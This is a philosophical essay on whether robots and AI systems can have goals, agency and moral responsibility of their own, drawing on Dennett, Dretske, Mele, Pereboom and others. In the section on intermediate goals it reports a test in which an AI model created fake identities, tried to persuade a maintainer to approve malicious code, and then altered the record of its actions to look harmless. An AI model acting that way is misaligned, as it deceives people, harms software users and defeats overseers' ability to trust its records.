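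The account has more difficulty with goals that have nothing to do with staying alive. A dying man may carefully plan his funeral, though the plan won't help him survive. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer by pointing to habits and social ways of life, which they allow can also sustain themselves and bring their own norms. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. But the more kinds of self-maintenance count, the easier it becomes for a robot to qualify. A habit that grew stronger each time a robot performed it, and faded if the robot neglected it, might be enough for a simple norm. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest in their 2009 paper that researchers could use robot models to explore this possibility.

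Living things also pursue goals that serve something larger. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) describes a film from the late 1950s in which a human immune cell chases a zigzagging bacterium between red blood cells and eventually devours it. It asks whether this is agency, and says that biologists have no widely accepted theory of agency. The chase mainly protects the person whose blood it is. If that makes the person the real agent, we could equally say that the hospital is the agent and the delivery robot is one of its cells. But if the cell is an agent even though it works for a larger body, the robot can't be disqualified for doing the same.

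### The robot that guards a sleeper

Daniel Dennett accepted that robots have derived goals, but argued that we do too. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he wrote mainly about *intentionality*, the way thoughts, maps and sentences can be about something. His opponents, including the philosophers Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske, thought that our thoughts have meaning in their own right, while the states of today's machines mean only what we use them to mean.

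Dennett began with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same size, weight and metal, so the machine accepts those too. In New York, this is a mistake. But if a drinks company picks the same machine for use in Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the meaning of its "coin accepted" state must depend on what people use the machine for. Dennett expected his opponents to agree about the machine but disagree when he said the same about people.

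Suppose you plan to hibernate until 2401 so that you can see the twenty-fifth century. Someone might run a motorway through any building you left your capsule in, so you build a giant robot to carry it around. You won't be awake to steer the robot, so it will have to find energy and recognise and avoid dangers by itself. Other people's robots may compete with it for fuel, so it should be able to judge when to cooperate. It will set itself goals you never thought of, some of its projects may last a century, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon you.

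The argument then goes roughly as follows.

1. You built the robot only to preserve you, so its goals derive from yours, however well it plans.
2. Natural selection produced our bodies and brains because they helped genes to survive. In the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase, we are "survival machines" for our genes.
3. So our goals derive from natural selection just as the robot's derive from you.
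4. If a derived goal can't be a system's own, our goals aren't our own either.

Dennett concluded that goals can be both derived and real. Someone could instead conclude that nobody has goals of their own, but that would again remove the contrast between robots and people. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that he was astonished that philosophers dismissed the second step as too radical, because he considered the biology behind it uncontroversial.

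He also pointed out that our interests can diverge from those of our genes. Brains evolved because they helped to spread genes, but a couple can use theirs to decide not to have children. If another robot talked your robot into abandoning you, its goals would have diverged from yours in the same way. In both cases, we couldn't work out what the people or the robot are now trying to do just from knowing what originally produced them.

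### What natural selection can pass on

The third step is the weakest. A shopping list with "milk" on it is about milk because the person who wrote it was thinking of milk. You wanted to stay alive, so you had a goal to give your robot. But natural selection and genes don't want anything, so a critic can say that we can't have borrowed our goals from natural selection.

Dennett anticipated this and replied that selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another, even though nothing in the process represents the reason. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. He also argued that if every goal came from an earlier goal, the series would go back forever, so the first goals must come from something that has none in mind.

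This is a good account of where goals first came from, but it doesn't show that our goals are derived in just the same way as the robot's. The critic seems right that the two differ, because the designer gave the robot a goal the designer already had, whereas selection produced creatures with goals where there had been none.

However, the critic still has to explain why our goals are original. Lacking a designer isn't enough, because a stone on a hillside has no designer and no goals either. Something else about us must make our goals original, such as how our brains work or what we have at stake, and we can then ask whether engineers could build it. If they could, the critic would have to show that a goal that would be original in an unplanned machine becomes borrowed when someone plans an identical machine.

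Nanay (2006) argues in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* that Dennett's comparison works only if natural selection helps to explain why we have minds, as a programmer's design explains why a computer's states mean what they do. Nanay thinks this requirement, rather than the lack of a plan, is Dennett's real problem, because some philosophers of biology deny that selection explains such things. Elliott Sober argued that selection only eliminates. Suppose a mutation gives an animal sharper eyes, her daughter inherits them, and the animal's short-sighted brother dies young. The daughter sees well because of the mutation and inheritance, and her uncle's death does not help to explain it.

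Karen Neander replied that selection can help to explain a trait when changes accumulate over generations. Suppose that mutation B occurs in one birth in 100,000 and is useful only to animals that already have mutation A. If one animal in 1,000 has A, a new B will appear alongside it in about one birth in 100 million. Once selection has spread A to the whole population, this rises to one in 100,000. Selection has made the combination a thousand times more likely, although it didn't cause either mutation. That seems enough for the modest claim that selection helps to explain why there are minds. Nanay argues that Dennett relied on a disputed position in biology without defending it, and he has another objection to the comparison that applies even if the position is right.

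### Reasons that come from learning

Fred Dretske, one of Dennett's opponents, held that a machine could have reasons of its own if it acquired them by learning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he noted that something with a meaning can cause an effect that has nothing to do with that meaning. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but it would do so whatever the words meant.

In some thermostats, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. An engineer connected the strip to the heating because the strip's shape indicates the temperature, so the reason for the connection is the engineer's, not the thermostat's. Learning can make a similar connection without an engineer. A young blue jay that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly gets sick and afterwards avoids butterflies that look similar. Dretske explains such cases in three steps.

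1. A state in the bird's brain indicates that there are orange and black wings in front of it.
2. The bad experience connects this state to turning away, *because* of what the state indicates.
3. When the bird later turns away, what the state indicates therefore helps to explain why, and it is the bird's own reason.

Suppose two delivery robots slow down near people. Engineers programmed the first to do this. The second used to drive too fast, lost some reward each time it brushed against someone, and gradually learned to slow down. On Dretske's view, "there is someone close by" is the second robot's own reason for slowing down, but in the first it is only the engineers' reason. When Dennett described his survival robot to him, Dretske answered that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but couldn't have any when it was first made.

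Engineers decided what the second robot would lose reward for, so the robot didn't choose this itself. The blue jay didn't choose to find poison unpleasant either, so the robot's lack of choice can't be a reason to treat them differently.

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between when a state is acquiring its meaning and when it has one, and that any such line would be arbitrary. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its role during one animal's life, selection can do the same over a species' history. There is a reason why a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, though the chick surely has no idea what it is. Dretske accepted that his view rules out innate beliefs.

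Robots raise a further problem because they can be copied. Suppose engineers copy everything the second robot has learned into a third, which has never brushed against anybody. The two work identically and slow down at the same moments. Dretske would apparently have to say either that only the second robot has its own reason for slowing down, or that the third inherited the second's history. The first answer implies a difference between the robots that no examination of them could find, and the second makes it hard to explain why a cuckoo can't inherit its ancestors' reasons.

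Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) applied Dretske's criteria to reinforcement learning and to *supervised learning*, in which a machine learns to match the correct output for each input. Butlin found that both satisfy the criteria, because both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs. But he argued that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because only their training depends on what their outputs lead to.

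For example, suppose that a robot is waiting for a lift. Pressing the button costs it 1 point for the time it takes, and getting to the ward on the next step earns 10. If a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, pressing the button is worth

−1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

and standing still is worth nothing. Reinforcement learning will teach the robot to press the button because the lift then comes. A robot that learned by copying recordings might press it just as reliably, but its training only compared its movements with the recorded ones. It would have learned to press the button even if the lift in the recordings had never arrived.

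Butlin's distinction is useful, but it oddly implies that a robot that learns first by copying and then from rewards might become an agent during the second stage without any obvious change in how it behaves. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, usually counted the training process as the agent, not the finished policy.

In later work, Butlin argued that reinforcement learning systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can reasonably count as acting for reasons. The delivery robot searches ahead, but nobody trained it, so on Dretske's view its reasons would still belong to its engineers. Although the Sokoban players only push boxes, they are better candidates because they learned from rewards and also seem to plan ahead.

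### Means, intermediate goals and final goals

People who deny that robots choose their goals may have any of three abilities in mind. A robot might choose only the means to a goal, such as which corridor to take. It might also choose *intermediate goals*, such as getting someone to hold a door open, and then look for ways to achieve those. Or it might revise its *final goals*, perhaps giving up deliveries because it has come to think something else matters more.

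Present machines clearly choose how to reach the goals they are given. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls this ability weak autonomy and says that many current systems have it. The delivery robot uses it when it picks a route, and a 2025 study of the Sokoban players found that the players had worked out routes that nobody gave them. Some kinds of thinking may require nothing more than this ability. A taxi driver can think hard about how to reach a destination that her passengers chose. Unlike the robot, she also has a goal of her own, such as earning a living. But that goal affects why she is driving, and her reasoning about the traffic might be the same if she were driving only because someone had ordered her to.

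There is also evidence that machines choose intermediate goals, though it is stronger for software than for robots. Google DeepMind's 2026 planning model for humanoid robots seems to do this when it breaks a task into steps, but those steps may closely resemble ones it was trained on.

Fourie describes a more striking case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered the record of its actions to make them look harmless. Winning over the maintainer was apparently an intermediate goal, and the fake identities were a means to it. Fourie calls the evidence anecdotal, and it concerns a program with no body. But it shows that "its goals came from its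 programmers" can be a poor explanation of what a machine does, because knowing that the testers supplied the final goal wouldn't by itself tell us why the model created fake identities.

None of this evidence shows a robot revising its final goals. Yamada calls that ability strong autonomy and says that current systems can't set their own goals. His paper is conceptual and tests no robots, so it can't prove that none of them could. The curious robots that Tinker and colleagues trained weren't revising their goals when they played, because their objective rewarded curiosity. Retraining a robot with a different reward may change its final goal, but the engineers make that change.

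Yamada proposes that a strongly autonomous machine would need a function for rebuilding its own way of evaluating actions. But the machine would need a standard for deciding which changes are improvements. If its makers supplied that standard, the critic will say that the new goals are derived too. If the machine chose the standard itself, it either relied on an earlier standard or chose arbitrarily.

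People face the same difficulty. A nurse who leaves her job to look after her father may be giving up an ambition she has had since school. She judges that ambition by other things she cares about, such as her family, and she didn't choose all of those either. If a goal is our own only when we chose it by standards that we also chose, none of us has goals of our own. A more reasonable test is whether someone can use some of their values to question others. The delivery robot can't do this, because nothing in its software evaluates the destination a nurse enters. An engineer could add a second objective, such as not waking patients, and a formula for weighing it against speed. The robot would then trade some speed for quiet at night, but it still couldn't evaluate the formula.

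## Would a being whose whole life was planned by its maker be an agent?

Engineers might one day build a robot that could evaluate such a formula and replace it with a better one. They might also have worked out in advance that it would do this, and what the new formula would be. Everything the robot did, including changing its mind, would then be part of the engineers' plan. Philosophers have often imagined human beings in the same position, and their examples make it easier to see what such a plan would take away.

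### Discovering that we are artefacts

In his 1964 paper on robots, Putnam imagined a robot called Oscar that obeys the same psychological laws as a human being. He noticed that the usual arguments against Oscar being conscious, including the comparison of robots to phonograph records, depend only on the facts that robots are artefacts and that they are deterministic physical systems whose designers selected their behaviour beforehand.

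As far as we know, neither fact is true of us, but we could turn out to be wrong. Suppose we found convincing evidence that superintelligent creators had made us and had anticipated everything we would ever say. Putnam pointed out that if the arguments about Oscar were sound, we would then have to conclude that we aren't conscious, but nobody with toothache would accept that. The arguments also don't apply to some robots, since we can imagine one that isn't deterministic or whose behaviour nobody selected.

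This is a very good argument about consciousness, because we are surer that we feel things than of any theory about what feeling requires. It is less decisive about agency. A woman with toothache can hardly be wrong that it hurts, but she could be mistaken about whether she controls what she does, as Spinoza's thinking stone was. If she learned that creators had planned every word she spoke, she might reasonably wonder whether she had chosen any of them, and the answer might depend on how the creators carried out the plan.

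According to the reprogramming argument, a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it at any time. Putnam answered with the example of a criminal whom surgeons reform. He also pointed out that the robot Oscar has the same psychology as a human, so engineers can reprogram him only as far as surgeons could reprogram one of us.

This follows from how Putnam set up the example. It doesn't apply to the delivery robot, which engineers can reprogram far more easily than a person. But the ease of reprogramming shows only that the robot's dispositions are easy to change. A brain tumour can make a patient man aggressive within months, and we don't conclude that he was never really patient.

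### Steering a robot and building one

The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android that looks and behaves exactly like a human being. Its programmer stays connected to it and programs its responses day to day, or even moment to moment, so it never does or thinks anything the programmer didn't expect. Wolf thought the facts would justify regarding it only as a mechanic regards a car, not with the gratitude or resentment we feel towards each other. The android might choose what to do, but only because the programmer made it choose that way.

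Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* objects that this android is operated rather than programmed, like the remote-controlled vehicles that explore the ocean floor. To keep up the act, its operator would have to see what it sees and respond in time. Resentment would then be reasonable, as long as we directed it at the operator. Similarly, if a technician in the next building were driving the delivery robot with a joystick, a bystander who thought somebody had been considerate at the junction would be wrong only about who it was.

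To find out whether a programmed machine differs from an operated one, the same discussion introduces Ted, a paranoid man who rigs up a gun to fire when anyone opens his door. Later he builds an armed robot that patrols his yard and compares faces with a list of friends. It adds people to the list when it observes Ted talking normally with them at the door. One day a substitute postman comes, and the robot kills him. Nobody would send either machine to a secure psychiatric hospital, but Ted probably belongs in one. This leads to a general argument:

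1. Every agent must have original agency.
2. Anything that someone designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Every machine is something that someone, or some other machine, designed and programmed.
4. So no machine is an agent.

According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, learning wouldn't help, because a machine that learned from rewards would derive its agency from whoever gave them.

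The postman's death is a good reason to blame Ted. But whether the robot deserves blame is a separate question from whether it was looking for intruders. The second step is also hard to accept because it implies that if Putnam's creators turned up tomorrow, no human being would ever have been an agent.

Steering a robot, unlike building one, lets a person's later observations and decisions affect what it does. Suppose Ted changes his mind while the robot is crossing the yard. If he is steering it by radio, he can turn it round. If he only built it, and forgot to include an off switch, his change of mind has no effect. If a child climbs over the fence, the steered robot depends on Ted to notice her, while the other has to detect her with its own cameras. On Dennett's definition of control, Ted controls only the steered robot, though he is to blame for both.

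Planning a machine's behavior with perfect foresight differs from steering it, even though the designer would get everything that steering could give and would never need to intervene. The plan would work only if the machine did its own detecting and selecting, whereas an operator who steers a machine can do all of that for it.

### Diana's zygote and Professor Plum

Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, imagined a designer with this kind of foresight. Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the exact state of the universe and all its laws, and from these she works out that a zygote (a fertilised egg) made from particular atoms will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about. She makes the zygote, places it in a woman called Mary, and never interferes again.

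Mele's *zygote argument*, which he published in 2006 and which *Zygote Argument Remixed* quotes, has three steps.

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie isn't free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, his zygote's origin doesn't differ significantly from that of any normal human zygote in such a universe.
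3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele doesn't accept the conclusion himself. He sees no way to avoid the second step, so he advises *compatibilists about free will*, who think we could be free even if determinism is true, to look for a way to reject the first.

This is a *manipulation argument*, which starts from an imagined person whose choices someone else arranged and draws a conclusion about everyone in a deterministic world. Derk Pereboom's version moves more gradually from the imagined case to the ordinary world. As Buckareff explains in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Pereboom describes four ways a character named Professor Plum might come to murder Ms White for selfish reasons.

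| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly | When it happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that affects his brain | Just before he starts to deliberate |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to be selfish much of the time | At the start of his life |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly | While he was growing up |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world | Throughout his life |

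In every case, Plum meets four conditions that different compatibilists have proposed for acting freely. His action flows from his character, and nobody forces him. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He responds to reasons, so he would have decided differently if some of his reasons had been different. He can also understand moral reasons and control his behavior accordingly.

Pereboom then argues as follows.

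1. Plum isn't responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between one case and the next explains why he would be responsible in the later case but not in the earlier one.
3. So Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either.

If determinism is true, we are all in the position of Plum in Case 4. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases is that factors beyond his control determine his decisions.

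### No worse off than anyone else

One reply, which philosophers call *hard-line*, is to accept that Ernie is like everybody else in his universe and conclude that he is responsible too. Suppose that Ernie borrows money from a neighbour, finds out about Diana on the day it is due, and uses her as an excuse for not paying. The neighbour can answer, "Earlier events determined everything about me too, and I have always paid my debts." It isn't clear why Diana's knowing what would happen should excuse Ernie.

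List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a related reason not to demand too much. A judge deciding whether a woman broke a contract of her own free will doesn't ask whether she controlled everything that shaped her personality, a test nobody could pass. List instead asks about goals, alternatives and control, as Martela did with Voyager. Ernie seems to do as well on these questions as the neighbour does.

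Most of us think that an ordinary murderer is responsible, and few of us change our minds when we imagine that determinism is true. If nothing important changes between one of Pereboom's four cases and the next, we could start from Plum's responsibility in Case 4 and conclude that he is also responsible in Case 1. Pereboom needs us to be more confident that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 than that he is responsible in Case 4. Not everyone's intuitions favour manipulation arguments, and Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, argues that ordinary people's judgements about zygote cases don't support Mele's argument.

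John Martin Fischer accepts part of the hard-line reply. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he thinks that Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where the neuroscientists influence him only at the beginning of his life, but not in Case 1, where their influence is direct and immediate. Fischer holds that agents are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it is their *own*, and in Case 1 it isn't. His distinction is much like the one between building a robot and steering it.

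### How a person came by her values

A *soft-line* reply accepts that the manipulated person isn't responsible but finds a relevant difference between him and the rest of us, such as the history of his values. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), quote an example from an earlier book by Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he secretly has psychologists find out what drives Ann. Brainwashers then give Beth the same values and erase any competing ones. Beth now loves working twelve hours a day, and if she examines her new values, she approves of them, as Ann approves of hers.

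Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, even though they now have the same values and reason about them in the same way. If he is right, we can't tell whether someone is autonomous just from how her mind works today.

Appealing to history is convincing in Beth's case, because she had values of her own and the dean destroyed them. It is harder to do in Ernie's case, because Diana didn't erase anything and he presumably acquired his values as other people do, by growing up, making friends and thinking things over. Someone who wants to distinguish him from his neighbour has to rely on the fact that Diana *intended* the result. Buckareff mentions several philosophers who do this because they think a person in Ernie's position is carrying out somebody else's plan.

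Pereboom answers by imagining a machine that formed by chance, with no designer, and does to Plum exactly what the neuroscientists do. He thinks we would still excuse Plum, and concludes that the planner can't be what matters. *Manipulation and Machine Induction* (2022) defends the appeal to another controlling agent and argues that the machine example poses no real challenge to it. The disagreement matters for robots because having a maker is supposed to be what sets them apart from us.

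### What the arguments take for granted

All of this concerns free will and moral responsibility. Pereboom means a particular kind of responsibility, which *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains in terms of *basic desert*. Someone who is responsible in this sense deserves blame just because she did something she understood was wrong, not because blaming her would have good effects.

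An agent need not be responsible in this sense. The bear that steals food from campers is an agent, but it isn't responsible for taking the food. So even if Mele's or Pereboom's argument is sound, Ernie and Plum could be agents who aren't responsible for what they do.

Both arguments depend on Ernie and Plum being agents. Mele stipulates that Ernie deliberates reliably and has the beliefs he needs to make informed decisions. Pereboom says that even in Case 1, Plum's thoughts and actions are connected in the ways characteristic of genuine agency. If Plum were only a puppet, compatibilists about free will could say that he doesn't meet their conditions, and the example wouldn't threaten their view. Since both arguments start from the premise that a planned being thinks and acts, a defender of the rolling-ball argument can't use either one to show that it doesn't.

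We could still question Mele and Pereboom's assumption. Suppose Diana also arranges the stones on a hillside so that a ball released at the top will end up in a particular hole. She plans Ernie's life too, this time down to the last detail, so that one evening he will walk home over the bridge because the lower road has flooded. She designed both outcomes, and both were certain. But Ernie took the bridge because he saw the water and knew another way home. If the road had been dry, he would have taken it. The ball has no record of the hole, and if someone moved the hole a metre to the left, the ball would roll past it. Design and determinism apply equally to both and leave this difference between them, so together they don't make Ernie like the ball.

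Diana might do the whole calculation in terms of atoms, without thinking about Ernie's beliefs. But some of those atoms would be in his brain, and she would get the wrong answer if she ignored what happened there, because her plan works partly through his deliberation.

Ordinary manipulators also rely on other people's deliberation. A thief who wants a hospital porter out of the way might send him a false message that a patient is waiting in the basement. The porter does what the thief planned, but he goes because he believes a patient needs him, and he takes the lift because it is quicker than the stairs. We would say that the thief tricked him, but that he still went to the basement on purpose.

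Buckareff disagrees about Case 1, arguing that the neuroscientists take away Plum's agency and not just his freedom. He draws on a case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and then decides to produce the nerve signals needed to carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist. As with Davidson's nervous climber, the movement matches the intention but is connected to it in the wrong way. John Bishop called the deviance in Peacocke's case *heteromesial*, meaning that the causal route from intention to movement passes through someone else's intentional action.

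On Buckareff's account, someone exercises agency by forming an intention in response to reasons and then guiding the process until the intention is carried out. In Case 1, Plum forms an intention to make up his mind about killing White. But the neuroscientists then guide the process to the result they want, so Buckareff says that Plum doesn't decide anything. Buckareff considers the objection that a brain implant could also help produce a decision without destroying agency. He agrees, but says that an implant replacing damaged tissue becomes a working part of the person, while the neuroscientists pursue an aim of their own.

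Buckareff's argument works well for Peacocke's neurophysiologist, and it would apply to Wolf's android too. It is less convincing for Case 1, where the scientists press a button once and Plum then reasons for himself, though more selfishly than he otherwise would have. Buckareff says they *guarantee* the result. But in a deterministic world, someone who knew enough could guarantee the same result by leaving a newspaper where Plum would read it, and reading a newspaper doesn't stop him from deciding. Buckareff also limits his argument to direct manipulation, sets Ernie aside, and thinks that ordinary deterministic causes don't take away agency. If he is right, a robot that someone is steering may not be acting, but that is no reason to deny that a robot can act if its makers designed it and then left it to run.

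### Are programmed robots like manipulated people?

Hakli and Mäkelä, two philosophers at the University of Helsinki, apply the point about history to robots. People who deny that robots can be morally responsible usually name an ability that robots lack, and engineers answer that they will build it into the next generation. To avoid this reply, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that a future robot has every such ability, including consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect critically on its values. They argue that it still wouldn't be responsible.

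1. People can be morally responsible only if they are autonomous.
2. They aren't autonomous with respect to a value if they cannot get rid of it and did not themselves arrange to be in that position.
3. Engineers have to give a robot some values at the start, because otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, even to learn.
4. The robot can't get rid of these values, and they guide whatever it learns later.
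5. So it isn't responsible for actions that are rooted in them.

A robot differs from Beth because it had no earlier values for anyone to destroy. Hakli and Mäkelä answer with another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates someone with values she can't give up. Mele says these values are compelled even though they are innate. The reward in reinforcement learning works like such a value. If a robot learned to drive gently because it lost reward for bumping into people, its gentleness would still come from a reward it never chose.

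Hakli and Mäkelä repeated the conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), which also describes why people are tempted to hold machines responsible. When a machine that has learned does harm, its programmers may have been unable to predict or control what it did, so there may be nobody to blame. Some philosophers suggest that a person and a machine working together could share the blame as a single *hybrid agent*. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this too, arguing that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either.

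In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. He compares robots with imagined people who were designed, like Ernie, rather than with people who were interfered with later, like Beth. This seems the better comparison, because a robot's makers usually finish much of their work before it has any values to lose. Several theories allow that Ernie is responsible, so people who hold them would need a further reason to excuse a robot with the same abilities.

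The second step also has a problem. If it doesn't matter whether an agent was the source of a compelled value, as Hakli and Mäkelä say, then natural selection may have compelled us too. Most people can't stop minding pain, and none of us arranged to mind it. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that we can give up enough of our other values. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's outlook and becomes a mercenary, then some years later gives up nearly everything he believed in and campaigns for peace. They doubt that a robot could change like this, but they had already granted, for the sake of argument, that their robot could examine its values and adopt the ones best supported by reasons. Such a robot might change as much as the soldier's son did, so the fourth step is doubtful too.

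Even if their argument succeeds, it isn't a version of the rolling-ball argument. The robot they describe believes things, makes plans and worries about right and wrong, and they deny only that we could justly hold it responsible.

### Whether it feels anything

Hakli and Mäkelä assume that their robot is conscious. But a machine might meet every test of agency and feel nothing, like the one Formosa and colleagues imagined, and then perhaps nobody could wrong it. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) reports that on the standard view a moral agent must be conscious as well as rational and free. But we can wrong a bear or a newborn baby, though neither can do wrong, so even if a robot isn't responsible for what it does, it might still be a moral patient.

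Putnam's argument doesn't settle whether robots feel anything. He showed that being designed and determined isn't a good reason to deny that Oscar is conscious, but he thought the arguments that Oscar is conscious were no better. One critic, Kurt Baier, had argued that robots can't feel pain, because engineers could always reprogram a robot so that the state that makes it act hurt makes it act pleased instead. Baier thought that some human experiences, by contrast, are painful in themselves. Putnam replied that such reprogramming might be impossible if the state involved a complicated pattern across Oscar's whole brain. He also doubted that any experience is painful in itself.

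Putnam suspected that there was nothing to find out about whether Oscar is conscious. He imagined robots like Oscar building robots of their own and wondering whether these have sensations. The builders know everything about how the new machines work, and Putnam thought it obvious to us that they aren't missing some further fact. He believed that we are in the same position with Oscar, so the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery." He preferred to decide in Oscar's favour, because treating robots worse for having hard bodies seemed to him as silly as treating people worse for their skin colour. A commentator at the same symposium thought he was too ready to give robots the vote.

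The comparison is persuasive only if we already think that Oscar's sensations are nothing more than how he works. If Oscar feels pain, he and his friends may be missing a fact about their own machines, just as we may be missing one about him. If it hurts when someone rams a trolley into him, deciding that he isn't conscious won't make it hurt less. An engineer could trace every step from the collision to his cry, and establish that he moved out of the way on purpose, without learning whether the person with the trolley had wronged Oscar or only damaged his owner's property.
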